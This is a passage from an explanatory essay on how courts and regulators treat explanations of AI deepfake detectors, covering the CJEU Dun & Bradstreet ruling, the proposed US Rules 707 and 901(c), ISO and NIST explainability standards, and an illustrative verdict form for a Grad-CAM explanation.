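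The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision. It must describe concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A court could accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have changed the result, but a complicated formula would not be enough.

Suppose a bank automatically rejects a customer's identity photograph because the example detector flagged it. Under the judgment, the bank could give the customer all 25 million parameters, making the detector a white box in the access sense, and still fail to explain the decision. A post-hoc explanation might succeed, such as telling the customer that the score would have been 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5, if they had sent the original file instead of a compressed copy. The bank can verify this by running the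 detector on both files.

Text generated by a separate language model that received only the picture and the label would be much harder to defend, because it wouldn't describe the procedure the bank actually used.

A company can also protect its trade secrets. According to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the judgment requires a company to explain the procedure and principles rather than disclose the algorithm. If even that explanation would reveal a secret, a court or authority can examine the material privately and decide what the customer may see.

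This right normally applies only when a decision is fully automated, but the Court reads that condition broadly. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier judgment in which credit scoring counted as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score. The right might therefore still apply if an employee at the bank approves nearly every flag. Police investigations come under separate data-protection law.

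### Proposed American evidence rules

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert's methods to be reliable. A party might try to avoid this requirement by presenting a detector's output without an expert, perhaps through a technician who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, has been working on a new Rule 707 to address this problem.

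The 2025 draft would have applied Rule 702's reliability standards to "machine-generated" evidence, a term many people found too broad. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports an objection from the American Association for Justice that the rule could affect surveillance footage and location data, which courts routinely admit. Others worried that poorer litigants couldn't afford the necessary experts.

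The Committee's 2026 revision refers to "artificial intelligence" instead, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Its broad definition would probably cover the five-rule intrusion detector as well as the example detector, so a seller couldn't avoid the rule by building a white box.

The Committee addresses black boxes in its draft commentary, although it doesn't use the term. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party may overcome this if an expert explains how the system was trained and shows, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

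A post-hoc explanation is therefore unlikely to satisfy the proposed rule by itself. It might help an expert explain a result, but it can't establish an error rate. The Committee would also have courts consider:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether somebody can reproduce its output
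- whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to it
- whether the other side has enough information about how and why it works

Sellers may resist some of this. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) points out that many of the most capable detection tools are proprietary, and that a hearing under Rule 707 would probably require their makers to disclose error rates, training data and validation studies.

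The Committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for suspected deepfakes. The party challenging a photograph would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was fabricated with generative AI. The party offering the photograph would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. A detector's flag could be part of the challenger's evidence, but the draft doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

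Neither proposal is close to becoming law. In May 2026, the Committee decided not to publish the revised Rule 707 for comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The Committee heard from experts in October, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes panellists struggling to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. It adds that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had reported a deepfake challenge. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

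### Technical standards

Auditors often prefer to cite a technical standard, but the available ones don't set a simple pass mark. In September 2025, ISO (2025) published TS 6254, a specification on explainability and interpretability that describes methods that can help stakeholders, such as researchers and policy makers, achieve their objectives. A post-hoc explanation could meet one stakeholder's objective but not another's, so a seller who claims to follow TS 6254 should name the objective and the stakeholder.

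NIST, the American standards agency, published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The principles are voluntary. A system should give evidence or reasons for its output, and its audience should be able to understand them. The explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

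A heat map can provide some evidence for an output. Tests with its users and tests of its faithfulness are needed to show whether it meets the next two principles. The last principle concerns the detector itself, which no explanation can change. The example detector scores whatever the face finder crops, so to meet it, the developers would have to add a check that rejects unsuitable images.

### The right to a glass box

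Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin want the law to distinguish between black boxes and glass boxes, and to give defendants a right to glass boxes. In *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023), they use "black box" in both the access sense and the understanding sense. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), they propose a presumption in favour of glass-box AI in criminal cases, so the government would need strong evidence to justify anything else. They don't claim that criminal courts should necessarily use AI at all.

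Garrett and Rudin's case is partly about due process. People are entitled to notice and a chance to be heard before the government takes away their liberty, and Garrett told Duke Law School (2026) that a black box "offers no notice". Garrett and Rudin also argue that criminal-justice data contain many errors, which lawyers and judges can't detect in a system they can't interpret.

They also deny that glass boxes are less accurate. The research they cite, as summarised in The Regulatory Review's *The Dangers of AI in the Courtroom* (2025), found that black boxes perform no better than simpler models in criminal-law settings. This is persuasive for scores that use a few facts about a defendant, but less so for forged faces, where the best black box clearly outperformed DF-CBM, the concept-bottleneck detector. A government could offer a gap like that as its strong evidence. Garrett and Rudin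 could answer that the court should then rely on a human examiner instead of a detector.

The main reply is that a court needs to know how often a detector makes mistakes more than how it works. The Advisory Committee leaves room for this view because it allows validation studies to compensate for a system that nobody can explain. Supporters of this view could also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' finding that people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes. However, a defence expert has more time and a stronger reason to look for mistakes than the participants did.

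Showing that a detector has a low false-alarm rate takes many test photographs. If a seller tests 300 genuine photographs and the detector flags none of them, the detector's true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%. A detector with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same 95% confidence, the seller would need about 3,000 genuine photographs without a false alarm.

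The test photographs also have to resemble the one in the case. The Heartbleed detector's failure on new attacks showed that good results on one collection may not carry over to another. A low error rate on sharp studio portraits may be a poor guide to the error rate on a dark, heavily compressed frame from a security camera.

Crime Scene Investigator Network's *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights* treats testing and interpretability as separate requirements. It recommends a strong presumption in favour of fully interpretable AI when the government uses AI to produce evidence against a defendant. A defendant would therefore have more freedom than the prosecution to use a black-box detector, for example to show that the prosecution's photograph is forged.

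For forged faces, the reply based on error rates seems stronger at present, if someone independent has tested the detector on similar material. But an error rate can't show whether this particular flag is one of the errors. To check that, the other side's expert needs the parameters, the original file and the records of the run, even if nobody can fully understand the network.

### A form for the verdict

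A verdict for all these readers should record each finding separately, because each reader will need different ones. The entry below concerns a photograph that the example detector flagged as forged. The company has published the network's parameters and supplied a Grad-CAM map. The results, tests and access details are illustrative and don't come from an actual case.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
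| Sense of the term | White box in the access sense. Black box in the understanding sense. |
| Access granted | Parameters, code, original file and complete records of the run. No access to the training images. |
| Part of the pipeline covered | The map covers the final averaging and weighted sum. The records cover the face finder, resizing, score (0.77) and threshold (0.5). Nothing explains the earlier layers of the network. |
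| Audience | An independent forensic examiner. Nobody has tested whether jurors understand the map. |
| Criteria met | Not simulatable: one photograph would take a person about 127 years. Not decomposable: the 2,048 features have no names. Not algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense. |
| Explanation method | Grad-CAM, applied to z without the ReLU, so that the map also shows evidence that the face is real. |
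| Test results: explanation | Greying out the mouth lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.61. Greying out random regions of the same size lowered it to 0.74 on average. Repeated runs gave the same map. Randomising the weights gave a very different one (rank correlation 0.12). In a copy trained to rely on compression, the map still highlighted the mouth. |
| Test results: detector | On photographs with similar compression, it flagged 260 of 400 fakes (65%) and 12 of 400 genuine pictures (3%). |
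| Remaining unknowns | What the detector responds to in the mouth. Whether it relies on compression. Its error rate on pictures from this model of phone. |

The examiner can compare the removal result with the map. Suppose z is 1.2 for this photograph, and the four positions over the mouth contribute 0.9 of that. Without them, z would be 0.3 and the score about 0.57. Greying out the mouth gave a score of 0.61, which is fairly close. The mouth therefore seems to have mattered, but the test with compression shows that the map could highlight the mouth even if the detector was responding to something else.

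In this sample, a fake was about 22 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine picture (65% divided by 3%). The odds that this photograph is forged also depend on the other evidence, so this ratio alone doesn't make them 22 to 1. The sample had 12 false alarms in 400 genuine pictures, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7% to 5.2%.

The examiner could summarise the form for the judge: "Anyone can inspect and rerun this detector, but nobody can explain the rule it learned. The area around the mouth raised the score, and I can't rule out compression as the cause."

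### What the label "white box" would hide

If the company called this detector a "white box", which is correct in the access sense, a judge would probably assume that an expert could explain the flag. The judge also couldn't tell from the label that the map covers only the last 2,048 or so of the network's 4 billion multiply-adds.

Omitting the compression test would matter most to the defendant. If the owner sent the photograph through a messaging app that compressed it, the detector might have flagged it because of the compression. The defence could ask for the original file and run the detector on it, but only if somebody had told them that compression could cause a flag.

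The bare label "black box" might lead a judge to conclude that no one could usefully examine the detector, even though the defence's expert could rerun it, alter the photograph and check every figure in the form.

Either label could also stay in use after the detector has changed. If the company retrains the network, the assessor has to repeat the tests. Even if the company changes only the threshold, the error rates in the form no longer apply.
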